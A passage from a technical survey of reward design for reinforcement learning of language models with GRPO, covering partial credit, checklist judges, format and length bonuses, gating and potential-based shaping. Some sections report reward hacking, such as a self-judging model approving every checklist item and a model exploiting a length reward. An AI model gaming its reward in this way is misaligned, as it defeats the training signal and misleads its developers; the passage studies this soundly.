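It is less clear how much of the gain comes from partial credit. Dash and colleagues compared the checklist with a judge that gives one verdict on the whole response. The checklist scored higher with the smaller judge, at 84.2 to 80.8 percent, but the single verdict was slightly ahead with the larger one, at 85.6 to 85.0 percent. This comparison does not isolate the effect of partial credit, because a checklist also splits the judgment into easier questions. Rewarding a response only when it passes every item would have kept the easier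 questions and removed the partial credit, but Dash and colleagues did not report this comparison.

Their measurements allow a rough estimate of how such a reward would behave. When giving a single verdict on each response, the smaller judge accepted only 47.7 percent of those that were correct under the exact rules and rejected 66.2 percent of the incorrect ones. When judging individual requirements, it correctly identified 87.3 percent of the met requirements and 71.7 percent of the missed ones. The table gives the mean squared error of each reward for a prompt with three requirements, assuming that the judge's errors are independent. The error is measured against a perfect reward, which is 1 if a response meets all three requirements and 0 otherwise.

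| Requirements met | Single verdict | Fraction of items passed | 1 only if every item passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 3 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The fraction is far better than the single verdict at rewarding correct responses, and worse at rejecting responses that miss one requirement. That is the trade-off in Dash and colleagues' theory. Averaging several judgments reduces noise, and partial credit adds a bias that is largest for near-misses. They prove that the checklist gives a more accurate update for an incorrect response when

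(1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1)Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

where K is the number of items, Δ is the fraction of requirements that the response meets, q is the single verdict's rate of rejecting incorrect responses, and p′ and q′ are the rates at which the judge recognises met and missed requirements. For the response that meets two requirements out of three, the left side is 0.54 and the right side 0.34, so the condition fails. It holds for a response that meets only one.

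An all-items rule becomes less attractive as the list grows beyond three requirements. With seven items and the same judge, it would accept only about 39 percent of fully correct responses. Rewarding the fraction of items passed limits the effect of a judging error on any one item, which helps when the judge is noisy and the checklist is long.

The theory compares each update with the update from a perfect verifier-only reward. It doesn't address whether a model trained with that reward would sample correct responses often enough to learn from them. Also, an update with a smaller average error can still move probability away from correct responses on prompts where near-misses are common.

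Better checklists and better judges both improved the results. After 200 steps with the larger judge, the score was 81.0 percent with checklists the untrained model had written, 84.0 percent with those from DeepSeek-R1, and 86.6 percent with the true list of constraints. When the untrained model judged with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, training brought no improvement.

Dash and colleagues also had the model judge its own responses during training. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps, because the model could get more reward by answering "yes" to every checklist question than by writing better responses. Extra training on labelled judgments and a penalty on excessive approval prevented this, and the best run with these safeguards reached 77.0 percent. The collapse is reward hacking, a separate problem from displacement, because the judge had changed.

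### Credit for numerically close answers

In *CADENCE*, Jha and Kumar trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to imitate a teacher three times its size, and added a proximity credit that gives wrong numerical answers some reward for being close. They ran each setting with five seeds. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 48.7 to 69.8 percent with the proximity credit and to 66.3 percent without it. This 3.5-point drop was the largest from removing any single component.

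This is evidence that proximity credit helped within that method, but it is weak evidence about GRPO. The small model learned mainly from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which pull it toward good solutions regardless of the reward. The proximity credit was also small, since a wrong answer could earn at most 0.10, while a correct one earned between 0.30 and 0.45. The method applied these rewards directly, without subtracting a group mean or dividing by a standard deviation, so the credit for wrong answers stayed small.

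The model also answered almost half the problems correctly before training. In the three-answer policy, even a correct answer that starts with a probability of 0.15 can lose probability only if the near-miss earns more than the correct answer. The theory would therefore predict little risk from a reward of this size on an average GSM8K problem.

Jha and Kumar also report the gap between pass@1 and pass@16, which implies a pass@16 of 81.5 percent with the proximity credit and 81.8 percent without it. The credit made the model more likely to answer correctly on a single attempt, but it doesn't appear to have enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve without the credit.

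The paper's account of how the credit worked is unclear in places. According to the abstract, the credit raised the share of answers with a nonzero reward from 38 to about 55 percent, but the main text gives a starting figure of 49 percent. The main text also reports that only about 12 percent of wrong answers received meaningful credit, defined as a closeness score above 0.1. Under the formula, when the right answer is at least 1, any number that misses it by less than nine times its size scores above 0.1. Most wrong answers must then have contained no readable number, or one at least that far off. That is possible, since training cut answers off at 192 tokens, but it means the credit may have mainly rewarded the model for finishing with a number.

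### Unit tests

Programming is the most familiar setting for partial credit, because a program that passes eight tests out of ten has an obvious score of 0.8. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) notes that several recent projects use this pass rate as a reward to avoid silent groups on hard problems, but that its effects relative to a reward for passing every test are largely unexplored. The paper describes pass rates as sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading, and argues for rewards that stay closer to full correctness.

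When the reward is the fraction of tests passed, GRPO can reinforce incorrect programs. If one program in a group of eight is correct and the other seven each fail one test out of ten, the seven earn 0.9. GRPO gives the correct program an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, exactly as it would if the others earned nothing. But if one of those seven passes no tests, the correct program's advantage falls to +0.66, and the six programs that fail one test each get a positive advantage of +0.33.

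| Program | Advantage, 1 correct and 7 near-misses | Advantage, 1 correct, 6 near-misses and 1 total failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +2.65 | +0.66 |
| Passes 9 of 10 tests | −0.38 | +0.33 |
| Passes none | – | −2.63 |

A single total failure in the group cuts the correct program's advantage to a quarter of its value and changes the near-misses' advantages from negative to positive. Most of the update now discourages total failure. If only programs that passed every test were rewarded, the correct program's advantage would be +2.65 in both groups.

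Some designs give credit before a program passes any tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes a reward that raises a program's score to 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing any output. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This is meant to help a model whose programs often crash or print nothing, but a program that prints the wrong answer every time still receives 60 percent of the full reward.

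The effect of a staged score on the probability of a correct answer depends on how the model usually fails. Suppose the near-miss in the three-answer policy is a program that prints a wrong answer. If the other failures are syntax errors, the correct program's log-probability falls at a rate of about 0.030, whereas under a verifier-only reward it rises at the same rate. If the other failures run but print nothing, they earn 0.4, only 0.2 less than the near-miss, and the correct program's log-probability falls at just 0.002. If the model prints nothing in 78 percent of its attempts and a wrong answer in 20 percent, the staged score raises the correct program's log-probability slightly faster than the verifier-only reward does, at 0.036 instead of 0.032.

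These figures assume a separate logit for each kind of program. As with other near-misses, rewarding a program that shares most of its code with a correct one could also make the correct one more likely. A program that passes most tests with a shortcut that handles only common inputs has less in common with a full solution, even if its pass rate is the same.

### Why the results disagree

Differences in starting probabilities explain part of the disagreement. Partial credit failed most clearly when Shang and colleagues' models were good at one constraint but rarely met both. Models in the other studies started with much higher success rates. Command R7B scored 74 percent on IFEval, Jha and Kumar's small model solved 49 percent of its problems, and Qwen3-4B found a valid counterexample about a third of the time before GRPO began. Moving all of the probability away from correct answers is much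 harder when a model already succeeds this often. It can still happen on individual prompts without being visible in the average, since a model with 50 percent success may solve half of the prompts almost always and the other half almost never.

Unequal starting probabilities can't fully explain why partial credit fails, because in Shang and colleagues' appendix it also succeeded from unequal starting points. The structure of the task may explain the difference. Starting a response with a verb and including a certain keyword are separate skills, and practising one need not interfere with the other. In the SymCE task, the requirements conflict because many objects that satisfy a theorem's hypotheses also satisfy its conclusion. Credit for the hypotheses can therefore move the model toward ordinary examples of the theorem and away from counterexamples. This explanation remains a conjecture,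 since no experiment discussed here varied the relationship between the requirements while holding the starting probabilities fixed.

The studies also differed in what they compared partial credit with. Only Shang and colleagues compared it with a verifier-only reward in plain GRPO with an exact checker. Zouak and colleagues used an alternative that accepts some invalid counterexamples, Dash and colleagues used a single noisy verdict, and Jha and Kumar removed one component from a larger method.

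The experiments also differ in how they measured success. Shang and colleagues estimated the correct mass during training from the share of sampled responses that met both constraints, though only as an average over prompts. The other three experiments mainly measured success on test problems after training. Zouak and colleagues' main figures and Jha and Kumar's accuracy scores come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. If the probability of a correct answer drops from 90 to 60 percent on a given problem, greedy decoding will usually still produce it, and the score won't change. The pass@8 figures for SymCE come from random samples, but a model with a 60 percent chance of success on each attempt succeeds at least once in eight attempts more than 99.9 percent of the time, so these figures would barely change either.

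## Format, length and process rewards, and ways to restrict them

Rewards for format, length or reasoning steps measure features that correct answers often have but wrong answers can easily acquire, whereas partial credit measures how much of the task an answer completes. In one experiment with 50 rewards for such features, some raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points and others reduced it to almost zero.

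### Fifty rewards on the same model

The experiment comes from *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 reward functions in five rounds, giving it the scores of the earlier functions before each new round. They added each function in turn to three fixed rewards and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K for 500 steps, using GRPO with four samples per group.

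The baseline's fixed rewards are already shaped. They give 5 points for the required format, then add 3 for a correct answer or subtract 1.5 for a wrong one. A wrong answer within 10 percent of the right number gains 0.9 instead of losing 1.5, and one within 20 percent gains 0.5.

The paper ranks the rewards by F1, which usually balances precision against recall. Here every test question counts as correct, wrong or unreadable, and F1 equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is the accuracy, so ranking by F1 gives the same order as ranking by accuracy. The baseline's F1 of 0.609 corresponds to an accuracy of 43.8 percent. Three of the discovered rewards scored far below the baseline, with F1 scores of 0.172, 0.105 and 0.059.

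The next table shows the total an answer in the required format earns under each of these rewards and under the best one. The wrong answers in the table are not numerically close to the correct one.

| Feature that the added reward favours | Correct, with the feature | Correct, without it | Wrong, with the feature | Wrong, without it | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
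| None (baseline) | – | 8 | – | 3.5 | 43.8% |
| Reasoning of 100 to 400 characters | 11 | 7 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 9.4% |
| Reasoning that never contains the right answer | 9 | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.5% |
| Correct answer after at most 30 words of reasoning | 13 | 8 plus a smaller bonus | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.0% |
| At least three lines of reasoning, compared with one | 11 | 9 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 64.9% |

The paper attributes all three failures to strong penalties with no correctness gate, but that description fits only the first two, which reward wrong answers. The third, which did the most damage, gives its bonus only for correct answers, according to the paper.

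The totals suggest that the three collapses had different causes. Under the length reward, a policy with the baseline's accuracy whose reasoning always ran past 400 characters would average about 4.5 points. A policy that always stayed within the limit would average about 6.9, even if only 9.4 percent of its answers were correct. The collapse therefore raised the reward, which is reward hacking in the strict sense. On a problem that needs long reasoning, a short wrong answer within 10 percent of the right number earns 8.9 points, while a long correct one earns 7.

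That can't explain the other two collapses. Under the second reward, a model that matched the baseline's accuracy and wrote the right answer in its reasoning whenever it succeeded would average about 5.6 points. The collapsed model earned at most about 4.7 if its wrong answers were not numerically close. A wrong answer within 10 percent of the right number earned at most 6.9 points, while a correct answer that lost the bonus earned 7. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points even though correct answers in the required format always earned more than wrong ones.

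The paper reports that the model learned to avoid the right number in its reasoning and then guess. A gate would probably not have prevented this. The reasoning in a correct solution normally contains the final number, so even with a gate, the second reward would still favour the unusual correct solutions that leave it out.

The brevity bonus has a similar problem. In a group with two short correct answers, one long correct answer and one wrong answer, the long correct answer gets a negative advantage if its own bonus is below about 1.8. Training on easy problems can then teach the model to be brief on harder ones too, which ruins its answers. This is a conjecture. The paper's explanation is that the bonus for short reasoning dominated training before the model had learned to solve anything, but it's hard to see how a bonus for correct answers could do that when correct answers almost never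 occurred. The reward was also dangerous in combination with others. Accuracy fell to 2.4 percent when training used five rewards drawn at random from the 50, including this one.

The most successful reward and the length reward both give 6.5 points to a wrong answer with the rewarded feature. Their results differ because writing out several steps helps a small model solve word problems, while stopping after 400 characters often prevents it from solving them. In terms of the earlier condition for displacement, the direction that increases the number of lines seems to agree with the direction that increases the correct mass.

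The researchers also checked whether the model was padding its reasoning with empty lines. Correct answers averaged 6.47 lines and wrong ones 5.51, and 63 percent of the lines in correct answers contained arithmetic, compared with 51 percent in wrong ones. Another successful reward gave up to 4 points for a correct answer with visible calculations and never more than 0 for a wrong answer. Its accuracy was about 64 percent, so restricting the reward to correct answers made little difference when the rewarded feature was useful.

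These successes are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers chose the best of 50 rewards on the same test questions they used to report its accuracy, and they trained a model with it using only one seed. Some of the gain may also reflect formatting. When answers were read leniently, accuracy for one combination of three rewards rose from 58.5 to 67.7 percent, but the paper gives no lenient score for the baseline. Still, selection among noisy runs is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 21 points.

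### When a format reward outweighs correctness

A model can usually learn a required format quickly, but *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* gives a reason to worry that a format reward could do harm before then. The paper separates the model's reasoning from its final answer and examines how each part of the reward changes the reasoning.

Suppose a correct answer earns α, a wrong answer in the right format earns β and anything else earns γ. Every correct answer is in the right format. The update then pulls the policy towards two distributions of reasoning at once:

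- reasoning that led to correct answers, with weight (α − β) · P(correct)
- reasoning that led to the right format, with weight (β − γ) · P(format)

Suppose the correct answer and the near-miss in the three-answer policy both have the right format and receive a bonus of 0.5 for it. The weight on correctness is 1 × 0.02 = 0.02, and the weight on format is 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35. The pull towards formatted answers is therefore 17.5 times as strong as the pull towards correct ones, even though correctness earns twice the reward. The paper concludes that a model will tend to exploit the format reward on hard prompts where the format is easy.

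A larger weight doesn't by itself mean displacement. If every line of reasoning were equally likely to end in the right format, the second pull wouldn't favor any of them. It becomes harmful when the kinds of reasoning that reliably end in the right format differ from the kinds that end in the right answer. A length limit can create such a difference, because a model that gives up early always has room for a correctly formatted answer.

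The paper proposes dividing each part of the reward by how often the model earns it:

r(y) = (α − β) · 1[correct] / P(correct) + (β − γ) · 1[format] / P(format)

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The two weights then depend only on the reward values, 1 and 0.5 in the example, and rarity no longer matters. With exact gradients, the near-miss falls below the average reward and the correct answer gains probability.

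In practice, the two probabilities have to be estimated from the sampled answers. If a group has no correct answer, the first term disappears and leaves only the format reward, as with the ordinary shaped reward. The paper's experiments use a different training objective, so they do not test the correction.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Length penalties usually apply to right and wrong answers alike. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens from the reward, with four seeds for each penalty. The rest of the reward came from a learned reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, so the experiment tests length penalties but not a heuristic combined with a verifier.

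The penalty shortened the responses as intended, and general multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Other measures got worse:

| Measure | Lightest to heaviest penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Average length | from 204 to 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model stated in its answers | from 0.80 to 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | from 0.72 to 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | from 56% to 41% |

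An AUROC of 1 means the model was always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and 0.5 means its confidence didn't distinguish between them. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that suppressing one feature leads training to exploit a correlated one. Hedging adds words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a length penalty also discourages hedging. The 15-point fall in accuracy shows that a length penalty can do real harm without causing a collapse. The fall doesn't directly measure displacement, because the accuracy tests used different questions from the training data.

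The same paper warns against checking a modified reward on a fixed set of responses. It re-examined a published method for removing the correlation between length and reward. Across five reward models, the average correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the models had come to favour shorter responses, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length preference, whether that was for longer or shorter responses. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the same-prompt correlations are the ones that matter for it.

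They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that lowers the true reward or moves the bias elsewhere. The proof keeps the responses and rewards the same and changes only the model that training starts from, which leaves the scores identical but changes the outcome. They recommend training or selecting answers with the modified reward, then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the results as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had reported enough to show that it worked without lowering the true reward or moving the bias elsewhere.

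### Grading the reasoning

Other projects reward the quality of the reasoning instead of its surface features. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare solutions and score them on a 20-point scale. Despite the title, the model is a judge, because it doesn't check solutions exactly. Ties are rare because they averaged all possible scores, weighted by probability, instead of taking the most likely one.

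One study trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the MATH benchmark and rewarded each solution for correctness, format and reasoning, with the reasoning reward a weighted score between 0 and 1. Wrong solutions also received the reasoning score so that the model could learn from groups in which every answer was wrong. With three seeds, the model needed about 10 percent fewer training steps to reach a given accuracy.

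This is good evidence that rewarding wrong answers needn't hurt, though the gain is small. The judge could distinguish better reasoning from worse even when all the final answers were wrong, so the extra updates probably favoured steps that also appear in correct solutions. The comparison reports only average accuracy, so it doesn't show what happened on the hardest prompts, where displacement is most likely.

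A robotics experiment in the same paper produced a larger gain. The judge estimated a robot's progress through its task at each moment, and the robot learned from those estimates and the final outcome. It needed about 1.8 times fewer attempts to reach a given success rate, and its final success rate was 76 percent instead of 69 percent. By default, Kwok and colleagues added the extra reward only to successful attempts, which amounts to a correctness gate. The two experiments used different tasks and training algorithms, so the larger gain can't be attributed to the gate.

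### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

The simplest way to stop a heuristic from rewarding wrong answers is to multiply it by the verifier's output:

r(y) = v(y) + λ v(y) h(y)

A rejected answer gets a reward of 0 regardless of its features, and an accepted one gets 1 + λh(y). Some designs use a softer gate, which reduces the bonus for rejected answers without removing it. The table shows the results of both gates for the three-answer policy with exact gradients. The correct answer and the near-miss both have the rewarded feature, and the full bonus is 0.5.

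| Rule | Reward for the correct answer | Reward for the near-miss | Change in the correct answer's log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier-only reward | 1 | 0 | +0.030 |
| Bonus without a gate | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.005 |
| Soft gate, half the bonus for rejected answers | 1.5 | 0.25 | +0.020 |
| Hard gate | 1.5 | 0 | +0.045 |

With the hard gate, the probability of the correct answer grows 1.5 times as fast as it does with a verifier-only reward. The gate only changes the scale of the reward, because there is one correct answer and it always gets the bonus. GRPO divides out this scale, so with GRPO the two rewards give exactly the same updates here.

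GRPO also makes a soft gate almost ineffective on prompts where the model nearly always fails. When a group has no correct answer, GRPO's reward normalization cancels the size of the bonus, so half a bonus has the same effect as a full one.

In an ablation of H²R, a reward design that includes a gate, accuracy was 45.65 percent with a hard gate, 41.30 percent with a soft gate and 39.13 percent with none. These are the percentages that 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46 would give. If the test set was that small, the best and worst results differ by only three questions, and chance could easily account for the difference.

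Verma's search-agent experiments, in which no run with separately normalised rewards beat the gated baseline, also favour gating, though only indirectly.

### Why a gate is safest when correct answers are rare

With an ungated heuristic, the danger grows as correct answers become rarer. A gate removes this effect. Let G = Σ π(y)v(y)h(y) be the average bonus that the policy earns under the gate. The correct mass then changes at

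dp/dt = ‖∇p‖² + λ⟨∇p, ∇G⟩

Only correct answers contribute to ∇G, so every term in it has the probability of a correct answer as a factor, as in ∇p. When the total probability of correct answers shrinks, both parts of the equation tend to shrink with its square, so the second part doesn't come to dominate.

If each answer has its own logit and h lies between 0 and 1, there is also a simple guarantee. The correct mass can't fall as long as

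p ≤ 1 / (1 + λ)

This holds because the average reward V is at most p(1 + λ), which is no more than 1 under this condition. Every correct answer earns at least 1, so its advantage is never negative, and no wrong answer has a positive advantage. An update therefore never lowers the logit of a correct answer or raises that of a wrong one. With a bonus of 0.5, the guarantee holds until the model answers correctly two thirds of the time.

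Above that point, even a gated bonus can lower the correct mass. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and lacks the rewarded feature. Another 0.4 is spread over many correct answers that have the feature, and the last 0.1 over many wrong answers. With a bonus of 0.5, the average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.1. The first answer has a reward of 1, which is below the average, so its logit falls. Softmax distributes the lost probability among the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities. A fifth of it goes to wrong answers, so the correct mass falls at 0.0025 per unit of time.

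The fall in the probability of correct answers is temporary under exact gradients with separate logits, and a small fall matters little for a model that is right 90 percent of the time. But the example shows that giving wrong answers no reward isn't quite enough to prevent displacement, because the verifier-only guarantee depends on every correct answer earning the same reward.

### The costs of a gate

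A gate, like a verifier-only reward, does not help when every sampled answer fails. Jha and Kumar dropped their gate for this reason.

The second drawback appears when most answers are correct. If every answer in a group passes the verifier, even a tiny bonus can give a large negative advantage to a correct answer that lacks the rewarded feature, just as it can without a gate. A single wrong answer greatly reduces this effect. In a group with one wrong answer, six correct answers that earn the bonus and one correct answer that doesn't, the correct answer without the bonus gets a negative advantage only if the bonus exceeds one sixth.

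A bonus can make answers worse without lowering verified accuracy, even when it is gated so that only answers the verifier accepts can receive it. An October 2026 study of a gated likelihood bonus reported that response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. A gate can't prevent that kind of decline, because the verifier gives good and bad accepted answers the same score and the bonus then determines which are rewarded more. A wrong answer can also receive the bonus if the verifier mistakenly accepts it.

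A developer can reduce the second problem by not dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps a small bonus small in groups of correct answers. The developer can also skip groups in which every answer is accepted, but then the model never learns the preferred style on easy prompts. Neither change helps with groups in which every answer fails.

### Separate ranges for accepted and rejected answers

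HERO tries to learn from failed groups while still ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. It combines a verifier with a learned reward model, which scores every answer. HERO then rescales the scores within each group, separately for rejected and accepted answers:

- rejected answers receive between −α and +α
- accepted answers receive between 1 − β and 1 + β

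This is called stratified normalisation. It rescales the reward model's scores for the rejected answers so that the lowest becomes −α and the highest becomes +α. As long as α is less than 1 − β, every accepted answer earns more than every rejected one, however high the reward model scored the rejected answer.

The separate ranges rule out reward hacking if the verifier is accurate, but they don't rule out displacement. Suppose the reward model prefers the near-miss to the other wrong answers in the three-answer policy, and give the correct answer a reward of 1. The near-miss earns +α and the others earn −α. With exact gradients, the correct answer's log-probability changes at

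0.0303 − 0.1699 α

which turns negative above α ≈ 0.18. A narrower range protects the correct answer in this setting. The near-miss itself already beats the average reward once α exceeds about 0.03.

The result is similar for a group of sampled answers that contains a correct one. With one correct answer, five near-misses and two other failures, α = 0.1 gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.56, each near-miss −0.19 and each other failure −0.80. All the wrong answers are discouraged, the worse ones more strongly. Near-misses get a positive advantage only when α is above 0.2.

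In groups without a correct answer, however, α cancels, like the weight of an ordinary bonus, if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. So with separate logits and groups of eight, the correct answer loses probability on average even when α is very small, as it did with a very small near-miss bonus.

The rescaling is a second source of amplification because it stretches the scores of rejected answers to fill the whole range, even if the reward model gave them nearly equal scores. A difference of 0.001 in the original scores becomes 2α. Leaving out GRPO's division would keep the effect proportional to α, but the rescaled scores still wouldn't show that the original scores were nearly equal.

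No choice of ranges avoids this problem entirely. When every answer in a group is rejected, the rewards can produce an update only if some wrong answers earn more than others, and that update reinforces the wrong answers with above-average rewards. A developer has to decide whether those answers are close enough to correct ones for this to help. HERO's ranges limit the damage when a group contains correct answers, but when every answer is rejected, HERO's value depends on how well the reward model scores them.

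### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that can't change which policy is best. It begins with a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state of the task. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards if it is below 1. The system gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays the gain back if it later moves down.

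For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text written so far. Let s₀ be the prompt alone, s₁ the text after the first step and s_T the finished answer. Rewards for text normally have no discount, so γ = 1. Adding up the extra rewards gives

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the shaping rewards are summed over an answer, the intermediate potentials cancel. If every finished answer has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every answer to that prompt by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. With a discount, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the same argument applies.

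A process reward model can supply the potential. Suppose it estimates the chance of success at 0.3 before the language model writes anything. A correct solution raises the estimate to 0.5 and then 0.8, while a wrong one raises it to 0.6 and then 0.7.

| Solution | First step | Second step | Finishing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Wrong | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

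The wrong solution scores higher after one step, but the final deduction cancels that advantage. This deduction is essential. If the process model also scores the finished solution and gives a convincing wrong one 0.9, its total becomes 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The final score is then an ordinary auxiliary heuristic, and the guarantee no longer holds.

By the same argument, potential-based shaping can add only a constant for each prompt when training rewards only finished answers, because there are no intermediate steps. Lamparth and colleagues make this point about preference training, and it also applies when a verifier gives the reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the constant, so this shaping is safe but has no effect.

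A format bonus, a length penalty and partial credit all reward answers to the same prompt differently, so none of them fits the formula. They may still leave a correct answer with the highest reward if their weight is small enough. The theorem's guarantee is stronger because it holds for any potential, however large or badly chosen.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee covers only the end point of training. With exact gradients and no discount, potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every answer's reward, which leaves the whole path of training unchanged. So if the original reward causes displacement, the potential-based version causes the same displacement.

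The path of training can change when the step rewards are used separately. One common method gives each token the sum of all later rewards. For a token written in state s, the potential then contributes −Φ(s) to the advantage. This is the same for every next token, so it cancels on average and affects only the noise. In a failed solution, it can penalize steps taken from a promising position more and the opening steps less. A method that credits each step only with its own change in potential loses the cancellation. The first step of the wrong solution above would keep its +0.3, because the later drop in potential would not be subtracted from that step's credit.

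The normalisation in *DeepSeekMath*'s process-reward variant breaks the cancellation in another way. It subtracts the group's mean step reward from every step, divides by the standard deviation and then adds up the results. Let an answer have K steps, let K̄ be the average number of steps in the group, and let σ be the standard deviation of the step rewards. If all the step rewards are potential-based, they average −Φ(s₀)/K̄ over the group. The first step's advantage is then

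[−Φ(s₀) + KΦ(s₀)/K̄] / σ = Φ(s₀)(K/K̄ − 1) / σ

The total shaping reward should be the same for every answer, but subtracting a mean from each step makes it depend on the number of steps. With a positive starting potential, answers with more steps than average gain and shorter ones lose, so a reward that the theorem guarantees to be neutral becomes a bonus for length. Setting the prompt's potential to zero removes this particular effect on the first step. Subtracting a mean from each answer's total instead of from each step avoids it altogether.
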